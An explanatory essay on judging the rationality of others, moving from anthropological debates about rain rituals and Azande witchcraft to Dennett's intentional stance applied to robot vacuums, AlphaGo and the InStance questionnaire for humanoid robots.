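An outsider who judges a rain ritual has never checked the reliability of the people who taught the villagers about rain. But the outsider usually learned about rain from other people too. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, known for his fieldwork among the Azande of central Africa, makes this point in a 1934 essay on the French philosopher Lucien Lévy-Bruhl. Evans-Pritchard believes that rain has physical causes, but he didn't work this out and knows little about the meteorology. He accepts what everybody else in his society accepts. Someone who grows up with rain magic does the same, so Evans-Pritchard thinks neither belief is a sign of higher or lower intelligence.

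He still thinks that the European account of rain agrees with the objective facts and that the magical account doesn't. A person can therefore hold a false belief about rain without reasoning any worse than someone who holds a true one.

In the opening pages of *The Sociology of Religion*, Weber compares the rainmaker with someone rubbing sticks for sparks. He calls magical behaviour "relatively rational" because it follows rules of experience, though he adds that it need not fit a scheme of means and ends. In his view, only "we", with our modern views of nature, can sort its causal claims into correct and fallacious ones. The performer instead distinguishes between more and less ordinary things. Not every stone has magical power, for example, and not everyone can enter the ecstatic state that influencing the weather supposedly requires. So the actor and the observer may disagree both about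 the chance of rain and about how to determine it.

### Mistaken explanation or expression

The Victorian anthropologists Edward Tylor and James Frazer thought that magic was a failed attempt at science. According to Dennis and Rooke's *Zande magic and the Dawkins delusion*, Tylor and Frazer held that the magician observes and infers much as a scientist does, but mistakes a resemblance between two things for a real link. One of the rainmakers Frazer describes sprinkled water on the ground from a handbell, which fits this account well because the falling water resembles rain.

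If magic is a failed hypothesis, somebody should have noticed that it fails. Frazer answers that rain always follows a rain ceremony sooner or later, so people can be excused for taking the rain as proof. In *The Mythology in Our Language*, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein finds it strange that these people never noticed that it rains sooner or later anyway. He also points out that the man who stabs a picture of his enemy builds a real hut out of wood and carves his arrows with skill. Someone so competent seems unlikely to be hopelessly confused about causes. But people could perform a useless rain ritual for generations without noticing that it doesn't work, because its failure is harder to see than the collapse of a badly built hut.

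Another complaint about the early theorists concerns their method, which *Religion in Primitive Society* describes as introspection. They asked themselves how they would think if they were "a savage". This put the observer's own reasoning in place of the actor's stock of knowledge, and nobody had checked whether the answer was right.

Robin Horton, an anthropologist who studied African religions, compares traditional religious systems to scientific theories. He argues that both look for causal connections and partly succeed, although the scientific method is more reliable. The main difference he sees is that people in a "closed" culture are unaware of alternatives to their beliefs, hold their beliefs sacred and feel anxious when something threatens them. The unawareness, at least, is a gap in knowledge rather than a fault in reasoning, much like never having heard of silver iodide, which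 is used to seed clouds.

Other anthropologists deny that ritual is an attempt at explanation. John Beattie compares the magician to an artist, who wants to say something important in fitting symbols. He thinks testing a ritual like a hypothesis is as misguided as testing a sonnet that way. Edmund Leach, who worked in highland Burma, treats the spirits of Kachin religion as ways of describing relations between real people, with the gods standing for honourable relations and the witches for jealousy and malice.

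Wittgenstein's examples make it easier to believe that a ritual need not rest on a mistaken belief about cause and effect. People kiss a picture of someone they love without expecting the kiss to affect that person. In one adoption ceremony, a woman pulls a boy through her clothes, and it would be crazy to suppose she thinks she has given birth to him. But Wittgenstein accepts that some practices do rest on false ideas about how things work, such as trying to draw off an illness as if it were a liquid.

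On the expressive view, the ritual in the village example has a value of its own. If the villagers value the gathering at 8 and give up 5 to hold it, they come out 3 ahead even if the ritual never brings rain. Many rituals may well have this kind of value. But, as with the driver's supposed need to blow off steam, the observer needs independent evidence that the villagers care about the gathering.

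The sociologist Steven Lukes objects that believers accept their beliefs as true, and that calling a belief a metaphor doesn't explain why anyone holds it. His objection seems right for a villager who sincerely says the ritual brings rain. It is weaker for the adopting mother, who would presumably be puzzled if you asked whether she had really given birth.

### Winch and the Azande

The Azande attribute many misfortunes to witchcraft and use oracles to find out who is responsible. To consult the oracle they trust most, they give poison to a chicken and see whether it dies. Evans-Pritchard kept a supply of the poison and ran his own household by the results. Dennis and Rooke quote him as saying that this was as satisfactory a way of running his affairs as any other he knew.

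Evans-Pritchard nevertheless maintained that witches, as the Azande conceive them, cannot exist. The philosopher Peter Winch attacked this position in a 1964 essay, *Understanding a Primitive Society*. According to Mounce (1973), in an article with the same title, the two agree that the Azande differ from Europeans because they live in a different form of society, not because their brains are structured differently. They disagree when Evans-Pritchard adds that European explanations are superior because they fit the objective facts. Winch replies that this comparison needs a concept of reality that makes sense outside science, whereas Evans-Pritchard is using the scientific one.

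Evans-Pritchard and Winch disagree most clearly about an apparent contradiction in Azande beliefs about witchcraft. The Azande believe that witchcraft is a substance in the body, that men inherit it through the male line and that an examination after death can reveal it. Since a clan consists of relatives through the male line, it seems to follow that if one man is proven a witch, his whole clan are witches. Azande see the sense of this argument but don't accept the conclusion. Evans-Pritchard thinks they miss the contradiction because they have no theoretical interest in the subject. Winch thinks it is the European who is mistaken, in treating ideas about witchcraft as a quasi-scientific theory and drawing conclusions from them that the Azande never would.

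Winch reads Zande rites as expressing an attitude towards things people depend on and cannot fully control. In a passage quoted in *Understanding A (Secular) Primitive Society* (2006), he writes that whatever a man does, "he may still be let down", and that the important thing is to understand this and come to terms with it. The same article compares this attitude with that of Christian prayer. If the village's ritual works the same way, it could help people live with the risk of losing the harvest, and telling them that it doesn't affect the clouds would miss its purpose.

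Dennis and Rooke defend Winch by separating three of Evans-Pritchard's premises: cultures follow rules, an observer can learn those rules by living with people, and a culture's practices may rest on errors that comparison with science reveals. They want to drop the third and treat Zande beliefs and our own as equivalent. They are probably right that an observer can understand a practice without the third premise. Evans-Pritchard reports that he came to know people's answers before he asked his questions, often almost word for word. He could do this without deciding whether the oracle works. But it doesn't follow that both sets of beliefs are equally accurate, and accuracy matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether a ritual is worth performing.

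Winch's interpretation of the rites could also be right even if his view of reality is wrong. *Synopsis of Winch* separates his philosophical claims about rationality from his interpretation of Zande witchcraft, and the interpretation needs its own evidence. Some evidence counts against it. According to Evans-Pritchard, the Azande blame misfortunes on witchcraft unless they find strong evidence of another evil agent, or the cause is clearly incompetence, a broken taboo or a moral failing. For them, saying that witchcraft has ruined the groundnut crop is equivalent to saying that blight has ruined it. Witchcraft is therefore an alternative to ordinary causes as an explanation of the same events, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it only expresses an attitude.

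### Universal and local standards

Lukes tries to keep what is right in both views by dividing standards of rationality into two groups. Universal standards apply to any belief, and include basic logic and truth (agreement with reality). Context-dependent standards belong to a particular society or practice, and an observer has to discover them there. He thinks observers should apply both.

Lukes's argument for universal standards starts from translation. If the members of a society didn't distinguish truth from falsehood, an outsider could never agree with them even on which objects they were talking about, and so could never learn their language. If they couldn't see that a statement rules out its own denial, they couldn't pass on information or argue from it. This argument is close to the principle of charity, under which interpreters assume that speakers are mostly right. Lukes also notes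 that people everywhere make successful predictions, which would be impossible without a shared world to make predictions about.

An observer needs local standards to understand a statement such as "twins are birds", which Evans-Pritchard heard among the Nuer, a people of the southern Sudan. The Nuer associate both twins and birds with Spirit, so the statement expresses twins' special relation to God. An observer who knew only the universal standards would see a contradiction, because the Nuer also know that twins are human, and would call the statement false without learning what it means.

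Winch agrees that a demand for logical consistency limits which forms of rationality we can grasp, but denies that we can infer from this what counts as consistent in a particular case. Lukes replies that societies differ in the content of their statements, not in the logical relations between those statements.

Even if Lukes is right about that, the question of what counts as good evidence remains open. He treats belief on insufficient evidence as a failure by universal standards, because the believer hasn't followed procedures that reliably lead to truth. But he also says that societies have their own standards for how best to form beliefs. An observer and a villager can therefore agree about truth, logic and every rainfall record and still disagree about whether those records are sufficient evidence.

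The philosophers I. C. Jarvie and Joseph Agassi distinguish a weak and a strong sense of rational action. An action is rational in the weak sense if it is directed at a goal, given the actor's circumstances and opinions. In this sense, treating an illness with incantations is as rational as treating it with antibiotics. An action is rational in the strong sense if the actor also holds the underlying beliefs rationally, by some standard. They argue that magic is rational only in the weak sense, while science is rational in both.

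The weak sense of rationality is roughly the belief-relative standard, and the strong sense is close to the evidence-relative one. Jarvie and Agassi also draw on Evans-Pritchard's observation that a magician may be as critical as anyone about the details of magic but cannot criticise magic as a whole. This gives them a reason to deny that magic is rational in the strong sense, even when its practitioners argue carefully.

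The difficulty is that Evans-Pritchard also accepted his belief about rain from his society. If accepting beliefs in this way is irrational, most people in his society fail the strong test too, and if it is rational, the villagers may pass. Jarvie and Agassi could reply that meteorologists test their claims and the villagers' elders don't. An observer should give this difference a lot of weight when deciding which source to trust. But it is mainly a difference between the two traditions, and a villager who has never heard of the meteorologists can't take it into account.

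### What the villagers' evidence supports

Boudon argues that people often have good reasons for false beliefs, as Priestley did for believing in phlogiston. Following the sociologist Émile Durkheim, he applies this to rain rituals, which people hold when the crops need rain. Rain is also more likely then, so people do see more rain after rituals than at other times.

Suppose the villagers hold their rituals only as the wet season starts. Rain follows in 50% of the weeks with a ritual, and it rains in 30% of other weeks. Nobody has seen a wet-season week without a ritual. The villagers conclude that the ritual raises the chance of rain from 30% to 50%.

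These figures compare weeks that differ in two ways, the ritual and the season. To find the effect of the ritual alone, the villagers would need to know the chance of rain in a wet-season week *without* one. Call this chance *q*. The gain from holding the ritual is (0.5 × 100 − 5) − *q* × 100, or 45 − 100*q*:

| What brings the extra rain | *q* | Gain from the ritual |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ritual | 0.3 | 15 |
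| The ritual and the season equally | 0.4 | 5 |
| Only the season | 0.5 | −5 |

The villagers' records fit every row equally well. Another century of records would make the 50% and 30% figures more precise but would not help them estimate *q*. Their confidence that the ritual accounts for the whole difference is unjustified, and so is an observer's confidence that the season does, if it rests on these records alone.

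The observer will have other evidence, such as knowledge of how rain forms, and the villagers may have some too. If the villagers know that a neighbouring village gets the same rain without a ritual, or that the chance of rain is already climbing steadily in the weeks before the first ritual, their evidence favours the season over the ritual as the cause of the rain. An outsider who calls the ritual irrational by the evidence-relative standard has to show that the villagers know things of this kind, not just that the ritual doesn't work.

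They may also be right to hold the ritual even if they are unsure it works. If they assign a credence of *p* to "only the ritual" and 1 − *p* to "only the season", their expected gain is 20*p* − 5. The ritual is worthwhile when *p* is above 0.25, and at even odds the expected gain is 5.

Suppose that, over the years, illness forces the village to cancel 20 rituals at random, and it rains in 10 of those weeks. This result is about 5.7 times as likely if rain depends only on the season as it is if rain depends only on the ritual. A villager who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should now have a credence of about 0.15 that the ritual brings rain, and would expect to lose 2 by holding it. Continuing the ritual for the sake of rain would then fail the evidence-relative standard.

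The villagers could skip rituals on purpose to test whether the ritual or the season brings the rain. At even odds, they would lose an average of 5 for each ritual skipped, or 100 for 20. Even if this settled the question, the answer would save them an average of only 2.5 per ritual, since they would save 5 if the season is the cause and nothing otherwise. They would need 40 more rituals to make up the loss. So the villagers can have weak evidence, know that it is weak and still act sensibly by not testing it.

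The villagers may never have compared wet-season weeks with other weeks, which would be a problem for Boudon's explanation. If Evans-Pritchard is right, they believe in the ritual because they grew up with it, and the statistical argument is the observer's own. Boudon would then be repeating the early theorists' mistake of supplying reasons that seem plausible to him. The correlation could still help explain why the belief survives, since the villagers' experience would give them little reason to drop it. But an observer could claim it as the villagers' reason only after hearing them give it.

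### Asking for rain when rain is due

Boudon's explanation relies on the timing of the rituals, but Wittgenstein drew the opposite conclusion from that timing. Frazer describes tribes on the Upper Nile who credit "Kings of the Rain" with the power to give rain in the rainy season. Before the rains begin at the end of March, the country is parched and the cattle are dying for lack of grass. As that time approaches, each householder brings the king a cow and asks for rain. Wittgenstein argues that these people can't really think the king makes rain, or they would ask him in the dry months, when they need it most.

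The villagers' figures show the same problem. If a ritual adds 0.2 to the chance of rain in any week, and rain is worth 100 in the dry season too, then a dry-season ritual also gains 15, and we need to explain why the villagers don't hold one.

But disbelief isn't the only possible explanation for the timing. Farmers sow wheat only at certain times of year, and nobody infers that they doubt that seeds produce wheat. The tribes may think that the king can release the rain only once it is ready to fall. Later details in Frazer's account also support his side of the argument. If no rain comes, the people assemble and demand it, and if the sky stays clear, they rip open the king's belly, where they believe he keeps the storms. Near Abyssinia, people stoned a rainmaker called the Alfai to death after a great drought, and his closest relatives had to throw the first stones. Frazer's informant heard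 that one old man had given up the office because it had become too dangerous.

Weber's *The Sociology of Religion* mentions a milder case, in which south European peasants spit on a saint's statue when a favour doesn't arrive even though they have performed the customary procedures. It is hard to see why people who never expected results would punish a saint or a king for failing.

These reports deserve some caution. Evans-Pritchard complains that missionaries and travellers preferred to record what struck them as peculiar, and that writers like Lévy-Bruhl then picked out the most mystical examples. An anthropologist who lived in the village could look for more ordinary evidence:

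| What to observe | If the villagers see the ritual as a cause of rain | If it only expresses a wish |
|---|---|---|
| No rain follows | They look for a mistake, repeat the ritual or blame someone | They are disappointed but don't ask what went wrong |
| Someone asks about a dry-season ritual | They explain why it would or wouldn't work | They find the question beside the point |
| A cheaper way to get water arrives | They hold fewer rituals | They carry on as before |
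| Rain arrives before the ritual | They call it off | They hold it anyway |

No single row is decisive, because a ritual can be both a technique and a celebration. The villagers may also have ready explanations for a failure without having tested them. Evans-Pritchard lists 22 reasons why the Azande don't notice that their magic is futile.

In *The Mythology in Our Language*, Wittgenstein suggests another test, which is whether people give up a practice once they recognise the error behind it. He thinks that only practices people give up in this way rest on errors, and that a people's religious practices are different because pointing out a mistake doesn't end them. But villagers who see the ritual purely as a way to get rain should continue as long as their credence in it stays above 0.25, and a stranger's word may not lower it that far. They could become much less confident and still hold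 the ritual next year.

This problem doesn't arise if the rain comes early. The village needs only one good rain, so once it has fallen, the villagers have no practical reason to spend 5 on the ritual, however strongly they believe in it.

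## Predicting by assuming rationality: the intentional stance

An observer who knows nothing about the villagers' brains can predict that they will call off their ritual after early rain by assuming that they want rain, have noticed that it fell and don't like wasting effort. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this method the *intentional stance*. The observer treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what such an agent would do. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that people use this method on each other all the time, and that it also works on animals, chess computers and even, in a modest way, thermostats.

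### Where the robot will go

Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, illustrates the procedure with a robot vacuum cleaner whose battery light has just come on. The observer first decides to treat the robot as rational, then assigns it the beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose: that its battery is low and that its docking station is in the kitchen. The observer also assigns it the desire it ought to have, which is to recharge. A rational agent with these beliefs and this desire would go to the kitchen, so the observer predicts that the robot will.

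The observer uses their own knowledge mainly to decide what the robot *ought* to believe. Dennett's rule is to treat the system as believing all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available. To apply this rule, the observer must judge what is true and what the system has had a chance to notice, and can be wrong about either.

Suppose the owner moved the dock into the hallway while the robot was cleaning a bedroom:

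| Observer | Belief assigned to the robot | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| An owner who thinks the robot relies on its memory | The dock is in the kitchen | Kitchen |
| An owner who thinks the robot can detect the dock's signal | The dock is in the hallway | Hallway |
| A housemate who hasn't heard about the move | The dock is in the kitchen | Kitchen |

If the robot goes to the kitchen, the housemate's prediction is right only because both have the same outdated information. The owner knows more but can still predict wrongly by assuming that the robot has noticed the move.

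Dennett's rule makes this mistake easy because the observer starts by assuming that the actor's beliefs are true. Dennett allows for false beliefs but thinks each needs a special story, made up mostly of true beliefs. Someone may believe a false rumour because he correctly believes that Jones told him, that Jones is clever and that Jones wasn't trying to deceive him. In the robot's case, the story would be that it correctly recorded the dock's position this morning and has received no news since. Dennett adds that people are slow to accept that someone doesn't know a thing he had a chance to learn. Hardly anybody would believe "I didn't know the gun was loaded" from a person who had watched someone load it.

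The final step can go wrong too, because Dennett declines to define rationality. Datteri points out that observers who assign the same beliefs and desires may therefore expect different acts. For example, suppose two observers both think the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the dock being in the kitchen, 10 metres to the robot's left, and 0.4 to the dock being in the hallway, 2 metres to the robot's right. One thinks a rational robot tries the more likely place first, and so predicts the kitchen. The other thinks a rational robot minimises its expected travel distance, and so predicts the hallway. If the robot tries the kitchen first, it travels 10 metres when the dock is there and 22 when it has to turn back, so the expected distance is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 22 = 14.8 metres. If it tries the hallway first, the expected distance is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 14 = 9.2 metres.

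### The physical and design stances

The owner could also predict the robot's behavior without assigning it any beliefs. From the *physical stance*, an observer predicts what a system will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature, as a cook does with a pot on a hot burner. For the robot, this would mean tracing currents through its circuits. From the *design stance*, the observer ignores the physical details and assumes that the system will work as designed. You can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Likewise, most owners only need to know that the robot returns to its dock when its battery runs low, which they may learn from the manual.

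The design stance fails when the thing stops working properly. To predict what an alarm clock full of liquid helium will do, Dennett recommends going back to physics. The design stance is also of little use when the design is too complicated to reason about. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (Bridewell, 2022) gives the example of Lee Se-dol, a champion at the board game Go who played against the program AlphaGo. Lee couldn't predict AlphaGo's moves from how it worked, so he had to ask what a rational opponent would do to win. One move surprised him because it looked irrational.

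AlphaGo won the match, so the move was probably better than it looked. An observer who expects an actor to choose the best act can only predict the act that the observer *thinks* is best. This is a serious limitation when the actor is the better player.

Still, the intentional stance can be useful without identifying a single act. Dennett says that in a typical chess position it narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen with some merit. It may let you predict that a trader won't buy utilities today, even though you can't predict exactly which shares he will buy.

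Dennett argues that beliefs are more than a convenience for observers who don't know enough physics. He imagines Martians who can predict everything people do by calculating the movements of particles. A woman on the telephone says that her caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and asks for a bottle of wine. A human who overhears her predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian can predict the same thing only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. The human's success will look like magic to a Martian who has no notion of what people believe and want.

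Dennett concludes that the Martian has missed a real pattern. In his view, any system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts is a believer in the full sense. Observers are free to take the stance or not, but whether it works is an objective matter.

### Explaining an act that has already happened

An observer predicting an act has to decide what the robot believes before seeing what it does. Datteri notes that an observer explaining an act can start from what the robot did, assume that it was rational, and look for beliefs and desires that would make it so. If the robot heads for the hallway, an owner who expected it to go to the kitchen has some reason to think it detected the dock's signal. But it may instead want to clean the hallway and not have registered that its battery is low. The observed act rules out some combinations of beliefs and desires but leaves many others,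 which computational versions of the method weigh by their probability.

An observer can make any act look rational by attributing the right beliefs and desires to the actor. A robot with a low battery that drives away from the kitchen looks irrational, but Datteri mentions that an observer could treat it as rational by supposing that it believes there is a more powerful dock in the dining room. Supposing that the flustered driver needs to blow off steam works the same way.

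Dennett raises a version of this problem himself. The lectern in front of him could count as a perfectly rational agent that stays where it is because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. He replies that the intentional stance adds no predictive power here, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs to fit.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter rule, under which observers may attribute beliefs and desires only when this unifies episodes of behavior that otherwise have nothing in common. He thinks this would stop Dennett from treating thermostats as believers, presumably because one simple mechanism explains everything a thermostat does.

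In *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*, Grüne-Yanoff (2008) puts a similar limit on the rules that supposedly lead an actor from beliefs and desires to an act. The rules must be general, and they must not allow the actor to reach every possible conclusion. He illustrates this with "tonk", a logical connective invented by Arthur Prior. Tonk lets you infer "*p* tonk *q*" from any claim *p*, and then infer *q* from "*p* tonk *q*", whatever *q* is. Anyone who reasoned with tonk could end up believing anything, so a theory that includes it can't explain an act, because it would fit any other act equally well.

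By these tests, the robot's supposed belief about the dining room has to explain more than one turn. A robot with this belief should also head for the dining room from other parts of the house, and should change its plans if it finds no dock there. If the owner has to invent a new belief after every trip, these beliefs will fit the past trips but won't help predict the next one.

A related dispute concerns whether a good reason for an act is enough to explain it. The philosopher William Dray argued in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957) that historians explain an act by reconstructing the actor's reasons and showing that it was the thing to do, given how the actor saw the situation. The explanation can succeed even if the actor's beliefs were false, as long as the historian can see that the act made sense in light of them.

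Carl Hempel, who thought explanations in history need general laws just as those in physics do, replied to Dray that showing an act was appropriate doesn't show why it happened, because actors don't always do what is appropriate. Going to the kitchen would be just as appropriate for a robot with the same beliefs and a broken wheel, but that robot can't move. Hempel therefore added the premise that the actor was a rational agent at the time, meaning one disposed to do what is appropriate in such a situation. This premise is an empirical claim about the actor and may be false.

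Hempel seems right that the explanation needs this premise, but the premise is hard to test. The observer usually works out what the actor believed by assuming that the actor was rational, so can't use those beliefs to show that the assumption was correct. Separate evidence about the beliefs would help. For instance, the owner may be able to check where the dock is marked on the robot's stored map.

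### Actors who reason badly

People often make mistakes that others can easily explain. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay first published in 1981, thinks this is a devastating problem for Dennett. In his example, a boy at a lemonade stand gives him 2 cents too little change. Dennett's earlier writings suggest that when a prediction fails, we first suspect that the actor lacked some information or had different goals. But Stich's first thought is that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him.

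An ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so it can't get a sum wrong. It also can't forget to take something into account, whereas an astronaut might set the controls wrongly because he forgot about the gravity of an asteroid he can see through the window. Desires raise the same difficulty. Stich imagines a man who collects spiders and spends his holiday in the Nevada desert looking for one, though he dislikes the heat and doesn't find spiders very pretty. It is implausible that he *ought* to want the spider, but he does, and anyone predicting his travel plans would need to know that.

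Dennett could try to defend the assumption of rationality by arguing that natural selection weeds out creatures with mostly false beliefs. Stich replies that selection favours useful beliefs, and false ones can be useful. An animal that falls ill once from a food and then treats all similar foods as poisonous will be wrong about most of them, but it may well live longer.

In *True Believers*, Dennett says that the observer starts from perfect rationality and revises downward as circumstances dictate. Elsewhere, in passages that Stich quotes, he grants that people learn useful generalisations about each other's failings, such as that an opponent will forget about your knight once you move your queen, but he insists that these only supplement a basic framework of rationality. He also doubts that a theory of belief could simply permit a certain amount of error. He compares this to adding a rule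 to chess that a game with up to *k* illegal moves is still legal.

In *Making Sense of Ourselves*, Dennett returns to the lemonade stand. When the customer points out the mistake, we expect the boy to be surprised and hand over the 2 cents, because we assume he believed he had given the right change and doesn't want to cheat anyone. So the rest of his behaviour makes sense only if he is largely rational. Dennett holds that there may be no fact about exactly what the boy believed when he made the mistake. In a line that Grüne-Yanoff quotes, he writes that such cases "defy description in ordinary terms of belief and desire".

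This is a good account of what the boy does after the customer complains, but it doesn't help the customer predict the mistake. A regular who has noticed that the boy often gives too little change can predict it quite well. The regular relies on a pattern in the boy's errors, which someone who knew only what the boy ought to do would miss.

Grüne-Yanoff argues that patterns like this can explain an act without assuming that the actor reasons as people should. One of his examples is an experiment by Peter Wason and Diana Shapiro. People see four cards showing A, B, 2 and 3. They have to decide which to turn over to check the rule that any card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. They should turn over the A and the 3, because an A on the back of the 3 would break the rule. Most people turn over only the A. A plausible explanation is that they use *modus ponens* but neglect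 *modus tollens*, the inference from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P".

An observer who expected people to neglect *modus tollens* on every problem would soon make wrong predictions, though. Stich reports that people do far better on a version about envelopes, with the rule that a sealed envelope has a 5d stamp on it (five pence in Britain's old currency). The explanation must therefore be limited to some kinds of problem, which Grüne-Yanoff allows as long as it applies to more than a single case.

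Another of his examples is less convincing. In southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the percentage of mothers who never breastfed differed by up to 30 per cent between neighbouring regions, and infant deaths differed in proportion. Grüne-Yanoff thinks most mothers simply copied their neighbours, and counts this as bad reasoning because they could presumably have seen the difference in deaths. But within each village nearly everyone followed the same custom. A mother could see the harm only by comparing her village with others further away, as later researchers did with statistical surveys. If she couldn't make that comparison, copying her neighbours may have been sensible, and the observer is calling her irrational because she lacked the observer's data.

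Grüne-Yanoff's main conclusion still holds despite this doubt. He distinguishes norms for how actors should reason from norms for explainers, who should use general rules that don't fit everything. An explanation has to meet only the norms for explainers. Even so, he holds that it is meaningless to say that someone believes a claim and its denial at the same time. This concedes a little to Dennett, since it means that an actor needs at least some consistency to have beliefs.

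### Charity and humanity

The philosopher Donald Davidson asks for more consistency than that. On his version of the principle of charity, interpreters can make sense of people only if they take them to be mostly right, mostly consistent and after things worth wanting, all by the interpreters' own standards. Interpreters can still attribute some false beliefs. In an example that Grüne-Yanoff describes, someone looks at a ketch and takes it for a yawl, a similar kind of sailing boat. Davidson accepts that the person may have good reasons for this mistake, for instance because a normally reliable informant mixed up the two names.

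Richard Grandy made such mistakes central in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). His *principle of humanity* tells interpreters to look for a pattern of beliefs and desires as similar to their own as possible, so they should expect the errors that they would make in the speaker's position. Suppose Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The only man he can see with a martini glass is drinking water and isn't a philosopher. Another man, out of Paul's sight, is a philosopher with a real martini. An interpreter who wanted Paul's statement to be true would take him to mean the hidden man. But Paul doesn't know that this man is there, and anyone in his place would have been fooled by the glass. It is far more sensible to conclude that he has a false belief about the man he can see.

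The principle of humanity seems better than the principle of charity whenever the actor and observer know different things, because it requires the observer to consider what the actor could have seen or heard. Charity leads the observer to attribute beliefs closer to their own, as when the owner assumes that the robot must know about the hallway.

Stich reaches a similar view by a different route. He thinks we measure other people against ourselves rather than an ideal, and illustrates this with two factory workers. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop a dangerous operation. His data logically entailed an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a sign of trouble. But nobody could have known that the data entailed it until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months after the explosion, so we excuse him. Otto only has to order an evacuation when a red light flashes.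 If he says he knew the rule and saw the light, but it never occurred to him to give the order, we don't believe him. We look for a hidden motive because we can't imagine making that mistake ourselves.

Oscar's case also creates a problem for the evidence-relative standard. If his evidence supports everything that follows from it, then it supported stopping the operation, and he failed the standard, as did every other engineer alive. It seems better to count only what someone could reasonably have worked out at the time.

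When we judge others by the errors we would be likely to make ourselves, we do worst with actors who are very unlike us. Stich accepts that ordinary explanation by beliefs and desires does not extend to exotic creatures. Some robot vacuums, for example, will not cross a black rug because their downward-facing sensors register it as a drop. A person in the same position would see a rug, so to predict what the robot will do, its owner has to imagine having its sensors as well as being where it is.

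### Minds without rationality, and rationality without minds

Stich and Dennett disagree about how much rationality people must assume to assign beliefs. Datteri takes no side but argues that an observer can assign mental states without assuming rationality, and vice versa, though the intentional stance requires both.

Datteri uses *rational analysis*, a method that the psychologist John Anderson described in 1991, to show that an observer can assume a system is rational without assuming it has a mind. The researcher specifies a goal for the system, models the environment it has adapted to and adds minimal limits on how much it can compute. They then work out which behaviour would be best under those conditions, compare that with what the system does and revise the model if necessary. The method does not require the system to have desires, since a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a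 room within a certain temperature range without wanting to.

Anderson requires the model of the environment to contain only features the system can access. So an owner who predicts the robot's behavior without attributing beliefs to it still has to decide whether the robot can detect that the dock is now in the hallway, and can make the same mistake as before.

An observer may assign beliefs and desires to a robot and still think that it acts on them badly. The observer may also use law-like rules that don't assume rationality. One of Datteri's rules is that if the robot wants to recharge and believes that the dock is in a certain room, it will turn towards that room. Other rules might have it slow down, or make a complete turn and stop. The rules can even include bad logic. Suppose a robot believes that if today is Friday, it is laundry day, and also believes that it is laundry day. A rule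 might have it conclude that today is Friday, which doesn't follow. An observer could predict this conclusion by knowing the rule, but not by assuming that the robot reasons well.

The two methods often agree. If the dock is in the kitchen and the way is clear, an observer who assumes rationality and one who uses only the turning rule will both expect the robot to turn towards the kitchen. If the kitchen door is shut, the first observer will expect the robot to look for another way in, while the second has no reason to expect this and may predict that it will sit facing the door. Rules work well in familiar conditions, but an observer has to derive them, usually from the robot's design or past behaviour. Assuming rationality at least lets the observer guess what the robot will do in a new situation.

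Datteri suggests that using such rules may amount to a fourth stance, a *mentalistic design stance*, which ordinary people may well take towards robots. They could naturally think of a robot both as a machine that follows its programming and as something that represents where the dock is. In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby also look for a stance between Dennett's intentional and design stances, but for a different reason. They argue that some artificial systems behave rationally only within the domain they were designed for, so the intentional stance attributes too much to them and the design stance too little. The boundary of that domain is fairly clear for a vacuum cleaner but much harder to draw for a general-purpose language model. Whether such a model acts on what it seems to believe is a further question.

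A pedestrian may be sure that a self-driving car "wants" not to hurt anyone. Datteri points out that, before deciding to step into the road, the pedestrian also needs to know whether the car will act sensibly on that desire.

### What InStance and similar tests measure

Researchers have tried to measure whether people take the intentional stance towards robots. The most advanced questionnaire is probably InStance, which Serena Marchesi and colleagues introduced in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019). It presents 34 invented scenarios, each with three photographs of the humanoid robot iCub. Participants move a slider between two descriptions of what happened, one that refers to mental states and one that doesn't. The researchers convert each answer to a number from 0 to 100, with 100 at the mental-state end, and average the scores.

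In one scenario, iCub and a human are playing cards. When the human looks away, iCub leans towards their cards. Participants choose between saying that iCub was trying to cheat and that it lost its balance for a moment. In another scenario, a girl points at a ball and iCub hands it to her. Here the choice is between saying that iCub "understood" that she wanted the ball and that it "tracked" her hand movements.

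In the first study, participants leaned somewhat towards the non-mentalistic descriptions but chose a fair number of mentalistic ones. Marchesi and colleagues took this as a sign that people can adopt the intentional stance towards a robot, at least in some contexts.

Datteri argues that InStance measures only half of the intentional stance. Someone who thinks iCub wanted to cheat may or may not think it goes about cheating sensibly. The questionnaire doesn't measure this, so it can't show what that person expects iCub to do in the next game. Participants also read descriptions of an act that has already happened, so they choose an explanation and never make a prediction.

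Even the half that InStance does measure is a bit unclear. A robot that tracks a hand presumably has some internal representation of where the hand is, which is arguably a mental state too. And participants who choose "trying to cheat" may believe that iCub wants to cheat, or may only find this a convenient way to talk. Datteri thinks the second ambiguity rarely matters, since taking the intentional stance doesn't require believing that the robot really has a mind.

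He finds the same gap in other experiments. Wiese and colleagues (2012) found that people's attention followed the gaze of a robotic face more strongly when the researchers had led them to see the face as having a mind, for instance by telling them that a human controlled it. Chaminade and colleagues (2012) scanned people's brains while they played rock, paper, scissors against what they took to be a human, an intelligent robot or a random number generator. Two areas associated with thinking about other minds responded only to the human. Neither experiment tested whether people expected the robot to act rationally.

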